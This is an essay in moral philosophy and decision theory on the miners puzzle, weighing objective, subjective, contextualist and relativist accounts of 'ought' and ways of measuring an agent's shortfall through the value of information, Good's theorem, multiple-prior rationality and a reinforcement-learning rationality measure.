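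Andrić (2013), in *The Case of the Miners*, suggests what a perspectivist could say about the silent observer. People also use "ought" to say what would be best, as when they say that an earthquake ought not to have happened. The observer can correctly think that it would be best if the rescuer blocked shaft A. It doesn't follow that she ought to do this, all things considered, because she could save everyone only by luck. This seems a fair account of the observer's thought, but less so of the adviser's words, because the adviser wants the rescuer to do something and isn't just expressing a wish about how things might go.

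Perspectivists' main argument is that an "ought" should be able to guide the person it applies to. People ask what they ought to do in order to decide, and an answer that depends on facts they cannot discover doesn't help them. G. E. Moore, an early objectivist, replied that we can be justified in saying we ought to do something without knowing that we ought to, as long as it is probably true. Anne could then say that she ought to give her husband the medicine, because it was probably the best thing for him. But the reply doesn't help the rescuers, because there is no chance that leaving both shafts open is the best option given the facts.

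Moore's reply also fails in more ordinary cases. Kolodny and MacFarlane describe a driver approaching a blind intersection on a country road. There is almost certainly no car coming, so speeding through is almost certainly best given the facts, but she isn't justified in saying that she ought to do it. If the only danger were a mud puddle, she could be justified in saying so, even though the probabilities and the ranking of the outcomes were the same. Allan Gibbard's explanation is that objective "oughts" indicate only which options are better than others. To decide under uncertainty, the driver also needs to know how much better or worse they are.

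Some perspectivists make the stronger claim that a reason cannot require anything of a person who could not respond to it. In *Being More Realistic About Reasons*, Littlejohn discusses Thomson's example of someone who flips a switch and, through a chain of events she could not have foreseen, causes an electric flash that burns her neighbour. Thomson thinks the person ought not to have flipped it. Lord objects that she could have left the switch alone for the right reason only if she had some way of knowing about the danger. Without that, she could have done what Thomson says she ought to only by accident or foolishness.

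Objectivists can answer by separating what people ought to do from what they deserve blame for. They can say that the woman ought not to have flipped the switch but that nobody should blame her, and that the rescuers ought to block the right shaft but would deserve blame for gambling on it. Andrić finds the claim about the rescuers implausible. Many philosophers think that people deserve blame only for doing what they ought not to have done. If the rescuers saved all ten miners by guessing, they should feel guilty and bystanders should blame them. On this principle, it would follow that they ought not to have saved all ten in that way. Andrić admits that philosophers dispute the principle and offers the argument only as additional support.

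The objectivist's position is at least consistent. But the rescuer still has to decide what to do, and if "you ought to block the right shaft" doesn't answer her question, objectivists need another word for whatever does. Many philosophers conclude that "ought" has more than one sense.

### Several senses of "ought"

On the usual version of this proposal, the rescuer is right that she ought, in the subjective sense, to leave both shafts open, and the adviser is right that she ought, in the objective sense, to block shaft A. Objectivism and perspectivism are then compatible, because each is correct about one sense of "ought".

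Kolodny and MacFarlane object that the rescuer and her adviser would then be talking past each other. The adviser could accept everything she said about the subjective "ought", so it would make no sense for him to say "No" or "I disagree". They compare similar views to a conversation in which someone in Miami says, "It is warm here", and someone in Anchorage replies, "No, it isn't warm here."

They also argue that two senses would not be enough. Suppose the adviser doesn't know where the miners are but knows more than the rescuer about water. He can see that if she leaves both shafts open, a clay wall will collapse, seal off shaft A and send the flood into B. If she blocks A, the sandbags will eventually give way and half the water will go into each shaft. If she blocks B, all the water will go into A. So blocking A is now certain to save nine miners, while either of the other choices will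 save all ten or none.

The adviser says, "No, you ought to block shaft A." He is using "ought" in a third sense, relative to his own information. This differs from what is best by the facts, since he knows that one of the other two choices would save everyone, and from what the rescuer's information supports, since she doesn't know about the wall. Other advisers could know other things, and each would need a further sense of "ought". Jackson called this an "annoying profusion of oughts".

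*Contextualists* avoid the profusion by giving "ought" one meaning that depends on information supplied by the context, as the meaning of "here" depends on a place. If the information is always the speaker's own, the rescuer and the adviser still don't contradict each other, any more than the people in Miami and Anchorage do. A more flexible contextualist can say that in a conversation the relevant information is whatever the participants know between them. The rescuer's claim is then false, because the adviser's information counts too, and the adviser is right to contradict it.

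Kolodny and MacFarlane reply that advice can come from unexpected people. Suppose physicists running an experiment in a neighbouring shaft happened to hear noises from shaft A. If their information counts, the rescuer could hardly ever responsibly say what she ought to do, because she can't know what strangers may have heard. If it doesn't count, the physicists are not contradicting her when they tell her that she is wrong.

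### Relativism and the rejection of modus ponens

Kolodny and MacFarlane conclude that the truth of an "ought" claim depends on the information of whoever is assessing it, a view called *relativism*. The rescuer accepts the claim that she ought to leave both shafts open, and the adviser rejects it. They disagree, yet each is right to say what they do, because the claim is true as assessed from her position and false as assessed from his.

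MacFarlane and Kolodny make the same proposal about belief in a handout, *What You Ought to Believe*. A coin has landed, and someone who has not seen it says she ought not to believe it landed heads and ought not to believe it landed tails. Someone who has peeked tells her that she ought to believe it landed heads. Relativism predicts that, once she knows how it landed, she should take back what she said. If her first remark had been only about her information at the time, she would have nothing to take back.

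Relativism is also part of their answer to a logical puzzle about the miners. The following premises all seem true:

- If the miners are in shaft A, the rescuers ought to block shaft A.
- If the miners are in shaft B, the rescuers ought to block shaft B.
- The miners are in shaft A or shaft B.

It seems to follow that either the rescuers ought to block A or they ought to block B. But they ought to block neither. Objectivists deny that they ought to block neither. Perspectivists deny the first two premises and accept only weaker ones, such as "if the rescuers *know* that the miners are in A, they ought to block A". Andrić defends this denial by supposing that the miners are in A and the rescuers guess correctly. The rescuers have still exposed the miners to an irresponsible risk, so they haven't done what they ought to have done.

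Others say that the form of the premises is misleading. Perhaps the first means that the rescuers ought to make it the case that, if the miners are in A, the rescuers block A. Then, even if the miners are in A, it doesn't follow that the rescuers ought to block A. Kolodny and MacFarlane answer with a stronger version of the puzzle. On the usual theory of "ought", the first premise, read this way, means that the rescuers block A in every ideal possibility in which the miners are in A. The second means the same for B. Since the miners must be in A or B, the rescuers block a shaft in every ideal possibility, so the unwanted conclusion that they ought to block one still follows.

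Kolodny and MacFarlane keep the premises and reject *modus ponens*, the rule that one may infer Q from P and "if P, then Q". They represent an agent's information as the set of possibilities that her knowledge leaves open. An "ought" claim is true relative to a set if the agent does what the claim says she ought to do in all the possibilities that count as best given that information. An "if" clause temporarily shrinks the set. To evaluate "If the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A", one removes every possibility in which the miners are in B. The rescuers block A in the best of the remaining possibilities, so the sentence is true.

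Suppose that the miners are in A. The rescuers don't know this, so their information still includes possibilities in which the miners are in B. Relative to that information, it is false that they ought to block A. Both premises of the inference are therefore true, but its conclusion is false. This happens because new information changes which possibilities count as best, as well as ruling some out. While nobody knows where the miners are, a possibility in which they are in A and the rescuers leave both shafts open is among the best. Once someone learns that the miners are in A, it is still possible but no longer among the best.

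Kolodny and MacFarlane argue that giving up such a basic rule would change little. The inference is safe for anyone who knows that P is true, since there is nothing to remove from the set. It is also usually safe when Q does not depend on anyone's information. For example, from "if the miners are in A, they have a jackhammer" and "the miners are in A", we can infer that they have a jackhammer. The rule goes wrong when someone merely supposes that P and then draws a conclusion about what people ought to do.

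They also cite a counterexample by Vann McGee that doesn't involve "ought". In the 1980 American presidential election, Ronald Reagan and John Anderson were the only Republicans running, and Jimmy Carter was the Democrat. It was true that if a Republican won, then if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would. A Republican did win. But it was not true that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would, because Anderson had almost no chance of beating Carter.

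*A Remark on Iffy Oughts* (Willer 2012) argues that we can solve the puzzle and keep modus ponens. Part of the case against modus ponens was a simpler argument, which used *modus tollens*. If the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A. It is not the case that the rescuers ought to block A. So the miners are not in A. This is absurd, since nobody can locate miners by thinking about morality. Kolodny and MacFarlane blame modus ponens because it can be used to prove that modus tollens is valid.

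But Willer points out that the proof also assumes that if a conclusion follows from some premises, it still follows when we add more. This is doubtful for claims about what someone ought to do. While nobody knows where the miners are, it is not the case that the rescuers ought to block A, but this stops being true once we add that the miners are in A. On Willer's account, each premise of an argument adds to the information used to judge what comes next. Once someone has accepted that the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A relative to that information. Modus ponens then never fails in such cases, though modus tollens does.

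Willer and his opponents seem to agree about what the rescuers may conclude but disagree about what makes an argument valid. Both deny that people who don't know where the miners are can infer that they ought to block a shaft. If the dispute is about validity, one can accept that "ought" depends on information without giving up modus ponens.

*A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (Caso, 2026) shows that one can also accept this without relativism. It gives a contextualist theory on which "ought" claims are true or false in the ordinary way, once the context has supplied a body of information. The standard theory ranks possibilities one at a time, so those in which the rescuers block the right shaft rank highest, even though the rescuers can't decide to do that because they don't know which shaft it is. Caso instead groups the possibilities by the action the rescuers perform in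 them and ranks all the members of a group equally. Each group is ranked only by the results that its action guarantees. Blocking neither shaft guarantees nine survivors and blocking either one guarantees none, so the rescuers ought to block neither. If we add the supposition that the miners are in A, blocking A guarantees ten survivors and ranks highest.

Caso agrees with Kolodny and MacFarlane that modus ponens is invalid. Caso's theory gives the right verdict about the adviser who knows about the clay wall, but it seems too cautious in other cases. If the rescuers were 99 per cent sure that the miners were in A, blocking A would still not guarantee saving anyone, so by Caso's official definition they ought to leave both shafts open, even though blocking A would save more lives on average. The tables of such averages that Caso also uses seem a better guide here than the definition. The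 theory also does not answer the argument from disagreement, which Caso leaves for another occasion.

### What advisers disagree about

Björnsson and Finlay (2010) answer it in *Metaethical Contextualism Defended*. They start from the rescuer's goal, which is to save the miners. If she only wanted to know what she ought to do given her present information, advice would be no use to her, because she would already have her answer. Suppose a physicist then tells her that the miners are in shaft A. The rescuer may have been right about what her earlier information supported, and the physicist can help her without contradicting her. That earlier question no longer matters, because she can now act on better information.

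Björnsson and Finlay point out that relativists need an explanation of this kind too. On relativism, the rescuer wants to know which "ought" claims are true relative to information she can have, but the physicist tells her which are true relative to the physicist's own information. Even if both are discussing the same claim, that does not explain why the rescuer should care what is true relative to someone else's information.

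The physicist's "No" still needs explaining. Relativists assume that it denies what the rescuer asserted, but Björnsson and Finlay show that people often use "yes" and "no" in other ways. If I say, "I was told that Sally stole the money", you may answer, "Yes, that's true, she did." You are agreeing that Sally stole the money, not that somebody told me so. If I say that I can't believe how healthy John looks, you may reply, "No, neither can I", without denying anything I said. People respond to whatever matters in the conversation, and when lives are at stake, the decision matters most. The physicist's "No" rejects what the rescuer is about to do. Björnsson and Finlay observe that she would more naturally say "No, don't do that!" than "No, that's false!"

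Their account also makes sense of judgements by people who know less than the agent. Suppose someone watching the rescue on closed-circuit television sees the physicist tell the rescuer where the miners are, but doesn't hear the location. Given her own information, the best choice is to leave both shafts open. Yet she can sensibly think that if the rescuer concludes "I ought to leave both shafts open", the rescuer is wrong. A simple relativist, who judges every claim by the assessor's own information, would expect her to think the rescuer is right.

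Kolodny and MacFarlane can avoid this result because they allow assessors to judge a claim by someone else's information when that is what interests them. But they then need to explain when people do this, and their explanation is likely to be as complicated as the contextualist's. Björnsson and Finlay suggest that the two views may have reached a stalemate, which seems right. The way people give advice shows that better information can overturn a decision, but not that the earlier claim about what the agent ought to do was false.

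### Knowing part of what the facts require

The miners case shows that people sometimes ought to do what they know is objectively wrong. Muñoz and Spencer go further in *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'*, arguing that even knowing you objectively ought to do something doesn't guarantee that you ought to do it in the sense that guides action.

In Muñoz and Spencer's version, there are a hundred miners, and ten will die if you block neither shaft. You know that, given all the facts, either you ought to block A or you ought to block B. If you ought to go to Paris, you ought to go to France. Likewise, if you ought to block A, you ought to block a shaft, and the same is true of B. So you know that, given all the facts, you ought to block a shaft. But you certainly shouldn't block one, because you may pick the wrong one and kill everyone. They call this the new miners puzzle. In the original case,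 you didn't know which shaft the facts required you to block, but here you shouldn't do something that you know they require.

The puzzle depends on the principle that if you ought to do something, you ought to do whatever it entails. Muñoz and Spencer support this by observing that it sounds contradictory to tell a guest that he doesn't have to wear a tie or scarf but does have to wear a tie. There would be nothing contradictory in this if having to wear a tie did not entail having to wear a tie or scarf.

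*Actualists* reject the principle, holding that whether you ought to do something depends on what would actually happen if you did it. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter imagine Professor Procrastinate, whom an editor has invited to review a book. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review, but if he accepted he would never write it, which would be worse than declining. Jackson and Pargetter think that he ought to accept and write, but that it is not the case that he ought to accept. An actualist can say something similar about the mine. Suppose that if you blocked a shaft, you would block the empty one. Blocking a shaft would then kill a hundred people, and it is hard to believe that you ought to do that, given the facts.

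Muñoz and Spencer reply that the objective "ought" concerns what you should do given full knowledge of the situation, and if you knew where the miners were, you would have no reason to guess. But this changes the case, because someone who knows where the miners are will block a different shaft from someone who is guessing badly. Blocking a shaft has good results when the informed person does it and terrible results when the guesser does. To know what the actual facts require of the guesser, we have to consider how she would choose.

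The actualists' objection seems strong, but most of the practical lesson still holds. Muñoz and Spencer agree that an adviser who can't tell you which shaft to block should not say yes when you ask whether to block one. The remaining disagreement is largely about how to use "objectively ought" for actions that you can perform in better and worse ways.

Muñoz and Spencer contrast the mine with an avalanche. A hundred climbers are in one of two caves, and the leader of a rescue team must decide which cave to send the team to first and whether to send snowmobiles. She doesn't know where the climbers are, but she knows the snowmobiles will save ten more in either case. She knows that she objectively ought to send the snowmobiles, and she should send them. Sending them makes things better whichever cave she chooses, whereas blocking a shaft helps only if it is the right shaft. Muñoz and Spencer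 conclude that people should be guided by what they know about the value of their options, and that knowing what they objectively ought to do matters only when it reflects this knowledge. An assessor who tells the mine rescuers, "You knew that you ought to block one of the shafts", may therefore be saying something true in the objective sense of "ought" without having found any fault in their decision.

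### Why not count only the facts the agent could know?

Perspectivists such as Lord and Kiesewetter hope to explain rationality in terms of reasons. They want to hold that reasons are facts about the agent's situation, that two people whose minds are alike from the inside are equally rational, and that reasons and rationality always require the same thing. Broome's example of a diner who can't know that the fish contains salmonella seems to rule out holding all three. Perspectivists answer that only facts the agent is in a position to know can determine what she ought to do, so on their view the salmonella doesn't affect whether the diner ought to eat the fish.

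Littlejohn argues that any limit of this kind is either too strict or too loose to make reasons and rationality coincide. If it is loose enough to let in facts about the situation, he thinks those facts can require the agent to act irrationally.

He also notes that the limit alone doesn't explain the verdict about the miners. It excludes the fact that the miners are in A, but it doesn't explain why the remaining facts favour leaving both shafts open. Explaining that requires a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and Littlejohn thinks perspectivists should adopt the standard one, which is to choose the option with the highest expected value.

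The new miners puzzle illustrates how a limit on which reasons count could be too loose. You know that there is decisive objective reason to block a shaft. If knowing this is enough to make the reason count, then a reason you have requires you to act irrationally. Muñoz and Spencer observe that on Lord's view, you have a reason only if you can also act on it rationally, which excludes the reason to block a shaft. But Lord hoped to explain rationality in terms of reasons, and he then seems to need a prior idea of what it would be rational to do.

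We can see the drawback of a strict limit by comparing the man in the bar, whose glass holds petrol, with a man who has exactly the same experience but whose glass holds gin. The second man knows that he has gin, and this seems to be his reason to drink. The first man can't have the same reason, because his glass doesn't hold gin, yet the two are equally rational. A perspectivist can say that both men know that a barman handed them something that looks and smells like gin and tonic, and that this gives them enough reason to drink. But then the fact that the second man has gin would make no difference to what he has reason to do. Littlejohn warns of this kind of result when he writes that "rationality crowds out reasons". If he is right, an assessor who wants to do justice to both the facts and the agent will sometimes have to give two verdicts.

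### When an assessor condemns a past action

Suppose the rescuers leave both shafts open and nine miners live. Afterwards it turns out that all ten were in shaft A, and an inquiry declares that the rescuers ought to have blocked it.

Objectivists think the inquiry is right. They can add that nobody should blame the rescuers, and even that the rescuers would have deserved blame for blocking shaft A. But they must also say that a reckless team that blocked A on a guess would have done what it ought to have done.

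Perspectivists think that the inquiry is wrong and that the reckless team would have done what it ought not to do. Andrić points out that even when we know where the miners were, it still seems right to have left both shafts open. He contrasts this with Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother while trying, on the best evidence he had, to avoid doing either. When Oedipus learns the truth, he concludes that what he did was wrong and had only appeared right. Andrić does not try to explain the difference. Perhaps the rescuers had allowed for their ignorance, so learning where the miners were does not show that they had relied on anything false. Oedipus had relied on false beliefs about who his parents were. If so, perspectivism is more convincing when agents know what they don't know than when they are mistaken, as Anne was.

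Those who distinguish several senses of "ought" will say that the inquiry's verdict is true in the objective sense and false in the subjective sense, and that only the subjective sense bears on whether the rescuers chose sensibly.

For contextualists, the answer depends on whose information the inquiry's "ought" refers to. Björnsson and Finlay think that after the event people usually mean the information the agent had, because it is too late to improve the decision. They find it natural to say in a debriefing that the rescuer was right to block neither shaft and that anything else would have been irresponsible. If the inquiry's "ought" likewise refers to the information the rescuer had, its verdict is false.

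Relativists need not agree with the inquiry, even though it knows where the miners were. MacFarlane and Kolodny distinguish asking what to do or believe from asking whether someone deserves criticism. Schoolchildren in the ancient world who believed that the Earth was flat were reasoning well, and it would be wrong to criticise them. MacFarlane and Kolodny think that people usually use "justified" for this kind of assessment, and that whether someone is justified depends only on the information they had. People normally use "ought" when deliberating, but they can also use it to assess someone, as when they console a friend by saying that she believed just what she ought to have believed. What she ought to have believed then depends on the information she had. So if the inquiry wants to know whether the rescuers deserve criticism, a relativist will judge them by what they knew at the time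 and say that they ought to have left both shafts open.

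## How can the gap between agent and assessor be measured?

The rescuers in the mine flood saved nine miners, but blocking the correct shaft would have saved ten. That difference of one life needs explaining, whatever the inquiry means by "ought". The *shortfall* of an action is how much worse it is than the best available action, judged by the assessor's information. An agent's choice may fall short because she lacked information or because she made poor use of what she had. Decision theorists can separate these causes if the agent and assessor agree on enough other matters.

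### Dividing the shortfall

Suppose that the agent and the assessor value outcomes in the same way and started out with the same probabilities, but the assessor has since learned more. His information is *finer* than hers: he can tell apart every possibility that she can, and also some that look the same to her. We then need three quantities:

- *V* is the expected value of the action the agent took, given her information.
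- *N* is the expected value of the best action she could have taken, given her information.
- *I* is the expected value of choosing with the assessor's information. For each thing he might learn, we find the value of the action that would then be best. We then average these values, weighting each by the probability that he learns that thing.

Once the assessor has learned something, the shortfall is the value of the action that now looks best to him minus the value he now gives to what the agent did. To find the expected shortfall, we average this difference over everything he might learn. The values of the best actions average to *I*. The values of the agent's action average to *V*, because an agent's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates that further information could lead her to. The expected shortfall is therefore *I* − *V*. Adding and subtracting *N* gives:

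expected shortfall = (*I* − *N*) + (*N* − *V*)

The difference *I* − *N* is the *value of information*, which *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) describes as a measure of how much an agent should be willing to pay to learn something before choosing. The difference *N* − *V* is what the action loses, judged by the agent's own information. An agent who does what her information supports has no such loss, but she still has an expected shortfall equal to the value of the information she lacked. If she had no way of getting that information, she could not have reduced this shortfall by choosing differently. So only the loss *N* − *V* is irrational.

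### The miners in numbers

If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, leaving both shafts open saves nine of them, and blocking one saves five on average. A fully informed assessor could save ten, so the value of full information is one life. Rescuers who leave both shafts open make the best choice given what they know, and their shortfall is always exactly one life. A rescuer who blocks a shaft at random has an expected shortfall of five lives, one because he lacked full information and four because he chose badly given what he knew.

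The gambler's shortfall averages five, but on any one occasion it is zero if he picks the right shaft and ten if he picks the wrong one. Half the time, an assessor who looks only at the facts will find nothing wrong with what he did. Over a hundred such floods, the careful rescuers would fail to do the best thing a hundred times and the gambler only about fifty times. An assessor who counted errors would rank the gambler higher, even though the gambler would save about 500 miners and the careful rescuers 900. Averaging the shortfalls gives the right ranking. An assessor judging a single occasion has only one shortfall, so he has to work out what the odds were when the agent chose.

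The assessor may also know more than the agent without knowing where the miners are. Suppose his evidence makes one shaft 80 per cent likely. Blocking that shaft would save eight miners on average, which is still fewer than nine. Blocking is better only if the probability is above 90 per cent, so this assessor agrees with the rescuers' choice. The table shows what happens as his evidence improves, assuming that the agent's odds are even and the evidence is equally likely to point to either shaft.

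| Assessor's confidence in one shaft | Best action by his information | Value of his information | Expected shortfall of leaving both open | Expected shortfall of blocking at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Leave both open | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 80% | Leave both open | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 95% | Block the likelier shaft | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 100% | Block the miners' shaft | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The gambler loses four lives by his own lights in every row. The rest of his shortfall depends on who is judging him.

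### Good's theorem

The value of information in the table is never negative. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never has a negative expected value for an agent who maximizes expected utility and updates her probabilities in the standard way. Whatever she learns, the best action given that information is at least as good as the one she would have chosen without it, so choosing with the information is also at least as good on average. The information has no value only if her original choice would still be best whatever she learned, which is why the 80 per cent evidence is worth nothing to the rescuers.

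Good was answering a puzzle about why people should prefer probabilities based on more evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, shows that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had discussed it in 1931. In her example, someone draws a card from an ordinary pack and lays it face down. The card has a mark on its back, and only a fifth of the marked cards are jacks, queens or kings. Someone who has noticed the mark should therefore put the probability that the card is a jack, queen or king at 1/5, while someone who hasn't should put it at 3/13. Both figures are correct given the evidence they are based on. Hosiasson, like Good, answered that a person who acts on the better-informed probability can expect to do at least as well as one who acts on the other. Frank Ramsey had also proved a version of the theorem in the 1920s, in a note later published as *Weight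 or the Value of Knowledge* (1990).

An agent can therefore admit that the assessor is better placed to choose without admitting that her own reasoning was bad. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) restates the theorem as the claim that a Bayesian agent "trusts a more informed version of itself". *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends Good's result to agents whose evidence shifts their probabilities without making anything certain, as the 80 per cent evidence does.

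How much the agent should want the information depends on how unsure she is. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* illustrates this with a graph of three actions, one of which is best only when the agent is unsure. The mine case has the same structure. If the rescuers are between 10 and 90 per cent confident that the miners are in shaft A, full information is worth one life. If they are 95 per cent confident, they should block A and can expect to save 9.5 miners, so full information is worth only half a life.

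Skyrms also sets out the theorem's assumptions. Acquiring the information must not change the situation. Costello violates this assumption in an Abbott and Costello film when he has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it. The agent must also be certain that she will respond sensibly to what she learns, unlike someone who expects to choose the worst option once she knows which it is.

The theorem can also fail if an agent treats her own choice as evidence about the state of the world. Skyrms uses a version of Newcomb's problem. You may take an opaque box, or take both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. An experimenter who is good at predicting people's choices has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that one. *Evidential decision theory* values an action by how good the outcome is likely to be given that one performs it, so it recommends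 taking only the opaque box. If you could look inside first, the theory would recommend taking both boxes whatever you saw. The experimenter has probably predicted this, so looking would be a sign that the opaque box is empty. A follower of the theory would presumably refuse to look, even though looking is free. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unrestricted theorem clearly false. This problem doesn't arise in the miners case, because the miners' location doesn't depend on what the rescuers choose or on how they would choose.

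Measuring the gap is more complicated in practice when the agent could have found out what the assessor knows. Suppose the rescuers could have telephoned the miners without delaying the rescue or endangering anyone. They could then have blocked the correct shaft and saved all ten. If they left both shafts open without telephoning, they saved one fewer person than they could have, even judged by what they knew. If they could have found out only by sending a scout, they should still have sent him if the delay would have led to half a death on average, but not if it would have led to two deaths.

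Thinking about evidence also uses resources. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* describes an agent who must guess a fact from a series of signals and loses a little utility each time he takes one in. He stops when the next signal would lose him more utility than it can be expected to gain him. He can therefore guess wrongly without being irrational, even if a signal that would have corrected him was available. So before treating missing information as an excuse or a fault, an assessor needs to know what resources the agent would have needed to get and use it.

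### When agent and assessor have different probabilities

Nothing in the rescuers' evidence may justify exactly even odds. If they have no idea where the miners are, one assessor might reasonably say 50 per cent for shaft A and another 70. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, deal with this by replacing the single probability with a set of them. They distinguish two standards:

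- It is *objectively rational* to choose one action over another if its expected value is at least as high on every probability in the set. The agent can then convince others that she is right.
- It is *subjectively rational* to choose one action over another if its lowest expected value on any probability in the set is at least as high as the other's lowest. Others then cannot convince the agent that she is wrong.

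*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) compares the set to a group of experts. A choice is objectively rational if every expert supports it. In the mine, the verdict depends on how widely the experts disagree.

| Probabilities that the miners are in A | Miners saved on average by blocking A | Objectively rational | Subjectively rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 70% | 3 to 7 | Leave both open | Leave both open |
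| 5% to 95% | 0.5 to 9.5 | No choice | Leave both open |
| 85% to 99% | 8.5 to 9.9 | No choice | Leave both open |
| 92% to 98% | 9.2 to 9.8 | Block A | Block A |

A choice can be objectively rational in this sense without being the best one given all the facts. In the first row, leaving both shafts open is objectively rational, although everyone knows it is not the best choice. Gilboa and colleagues say "intersubjective" would be a more precise word than "objective".

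Two principles connect the standards. *Consistency* requires that whatever is objectively rational is also subjectively rational. If others can prove that one action is at least as good as another, it would be odd if they could also convince the agent that she was wrong to think so. Under *Caution*, a certain result is at least as good as an uncertain one unless the uncertain one is at least as good on every probability. Given some standard assumptions about preference, Gilboa and colleagues prove that an agent who satisfies both principles must rank actions by their worst case. Leaving both shafts open saves nine miners wherever they are, so under Caution it is at least as good as blocking a shaft whenever the experts disagree about whether blocking is better.

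In the first row of the table, an assessor can prove to the gambler that he is wrong, because leaving both shafts open is better on every probability. In the second row the assessor cannot prove this, because blocking A is better if A is more than 90 per cent likely, and some of the experts think it is. To criticise the gambler there, the assessor has to appeal to Caution, which Gilboa and colleagues describe as much more demanding than Consistency, and which the gambler might reject.

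Caution also seems too strong in the third row. If the probability is between 85 and 99 per cent, blocking A has a worst case of 8.5 and a best case of 9.9, and refusing to block it because 8.5 is slightly less than 9 looks timid. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that many people find the worst-case rule unreasonable, and they mention using a narrower set of probabilities for the final decision. *Objective and subjective rationality and decisions with the best and worst case* (2020) keeps the whole set but evaluates each action by both its best and its worst case. If the rescuers gave the two equal weight, blocking A would score 9.2 in the third row, so they would block it. In the second row it would score 5, so they would leave both shafts open. This seems closer to what sensible people would do.

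*Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem no longer holds in general once agents have sets of probabilities. It could fail in the mine, for example. Suppose the rescuers are confident that the probability that the miners are in shaft A is 92 per cent. They plan to block A, which would save 9.2 miners on average. A gauge is about to turn red or green, with equal chances, but nobody knows how its colour relates to where the miners are. Perhaps red would make A certain, and green would then have to lower its probability to 84 per cent, so that the two average 92. Perhaps it is the other way round, or the gauge means nothing. After either colour, the probability could be anywhere from 84 to 100 per cent. Following the worst-case rule, the rescuers would then leave both shafts open and save nine. They can foresee this, so by their present estimate they would do better to block A without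 looking at the gauge.

This result depends on how agents plan for their own later choices. If the rescuers could commit to blocking A whatever the gauge showed, looking at it would not lead them to a worse choice. But without shared, definite probabilities, an assessor cannot assume that he would have chosen better just because he knows more. An assessor who had seen the gauge and followed the worst-case rule would have chosen worse than the rescuers did, by the rescuers' own estimate.

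### What should the agent regret?

Itzhak Gilboa, one of the economists who proposed the two standards, also suggests a less formal test in *Problems in Decision Theory* (Gilboa, 2011). Under this test, behaviour is rational for someone if she does not wish to change it after being shown an analysis of it that includes no new facts. A person who regrets a bet because she lost it may still have been rational to make it. But she is irrational if she prefers one option to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, and is embarrassed when a theorist points this out.

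Gilboa's test fits the division of the shortfall quite well. When the careful rescuers learn that the miners were in shaft A, they may wish they had blocked it, but only because they have learned a new fact. The gambler saved everyone, so he has no reason to regret the outcome. But someone can show him, using only what he knew at the time, that blocking a shaft would save five miners on average and leaving both open would save nine. If he then wishes he had chosen differently, he was irrational by the test, and he regrets choosing an option that would save four fewer miners on average.

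The two approaches disagree about difficult reasoning. In *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa (2014) adds that the agent must have been able to carry out the analysis when she decided. He gives the example of chess, where logic alone determines perfect play if the rules limit the game's length, but no person or computer can work it out. Someone who plays a losing move lacks no facts about the rules or the board. The formula would therefore count the whole loss as a loss by her own lights, because it assumes that agents see everything that follows from what they know. Gilboa thinks most people would not be embarrassed at failing to find the perfect move, so he does not consider them irrational. He contrasts this with framing effects, in which people choose differently when the same options are worded differently. None of the students who showed such effects in his classes tried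 to defend their choices.

Gilboa's verdict on chess seems right. To calculate what an agent lost by her own standards, an assessor should compare her choice with the best one she could have worked out, but the formula doesn't identify that best choice.

Gilboa acknowledges that the test has weaknesses. Whether someone was rational depends on whether she is embarrassed, and she may hide or fake embarrassment. The test can also favour people who don't understand the criticism. In his example, two people answer a questionnaire in a way that violates a standard axiom of choice, and a theorist explains the axiom to them. One understands it and wishes to change her answers, while the other doesn't understand it. By Gilboa's definition, only the one who understood was irrational. He accepts this because he wants theorists to use the test to find mistakes that people would correct if taught better,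 and explaining the axiom to the second person achieves nothing.

This is a serious drawback here, because being too stubborn to follow the arithmetic doesn't make the gambler's choice any better. It would be better to ask whether he would regret the choice if he understood the analysis, though an assessor might struggle to say what counts as understanding. Gilboa also notes that the test may be hard to apply to organizations, animals or computer programs. One can't easily find out whether a game-playing program regrets its moves, so researchers who want to measure its rationality have looked at its behaviour instead.

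### A measure for trained agents

In *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), Qian, Storkey and He propose such a measure for *reinforcement-learning* agents, which are trained on numerical rewards. They call an action perfectly rational if it has the highest true value in the environment where the agent is deployed. An action's true value is the total reward the agent could expect if it took that action and then acted optimally. The loss from any other action is the difference between its true value and the highest one. The *expected rational value risk* is the sum of these losses over a run, averaged over the situations the agent meets.

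This measure is the agent's average shortfall, as judged by an assessor who knows exactly how the environment works. The assessor doesn't blame the agent for bad luck, because the true values average over chance events. The measure also reflects the size of the agent's errors as well as their number.

Usually nobody can calculate this quantity before deployment, so Qian and colleagues compare it with the corresponding average in training and call the difference the *rational risk gap*. They attribute the *extrinsic* part of the gap to differences between the training and deployment environments, and the *intrinsic* part to learning from a limited number of training runs with a policy that keeps changing.

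Each part also has a proven upper limit. The limit on the extrinsic part grows with the distance between the two environments, both in where runs start and how the environment responds to actions. This distance is roughly how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one environment into the other. Errors about how the environment responds can build up, so their contribution to the limit grows with the square of the length of a run. The limit on the intrinsic part is higher when the program can represent more complicated patterns of value, since it can then fit accidents of its training. Some of this limit shrinks with more training runs, but the term that allows for changes in the policy during training does not.

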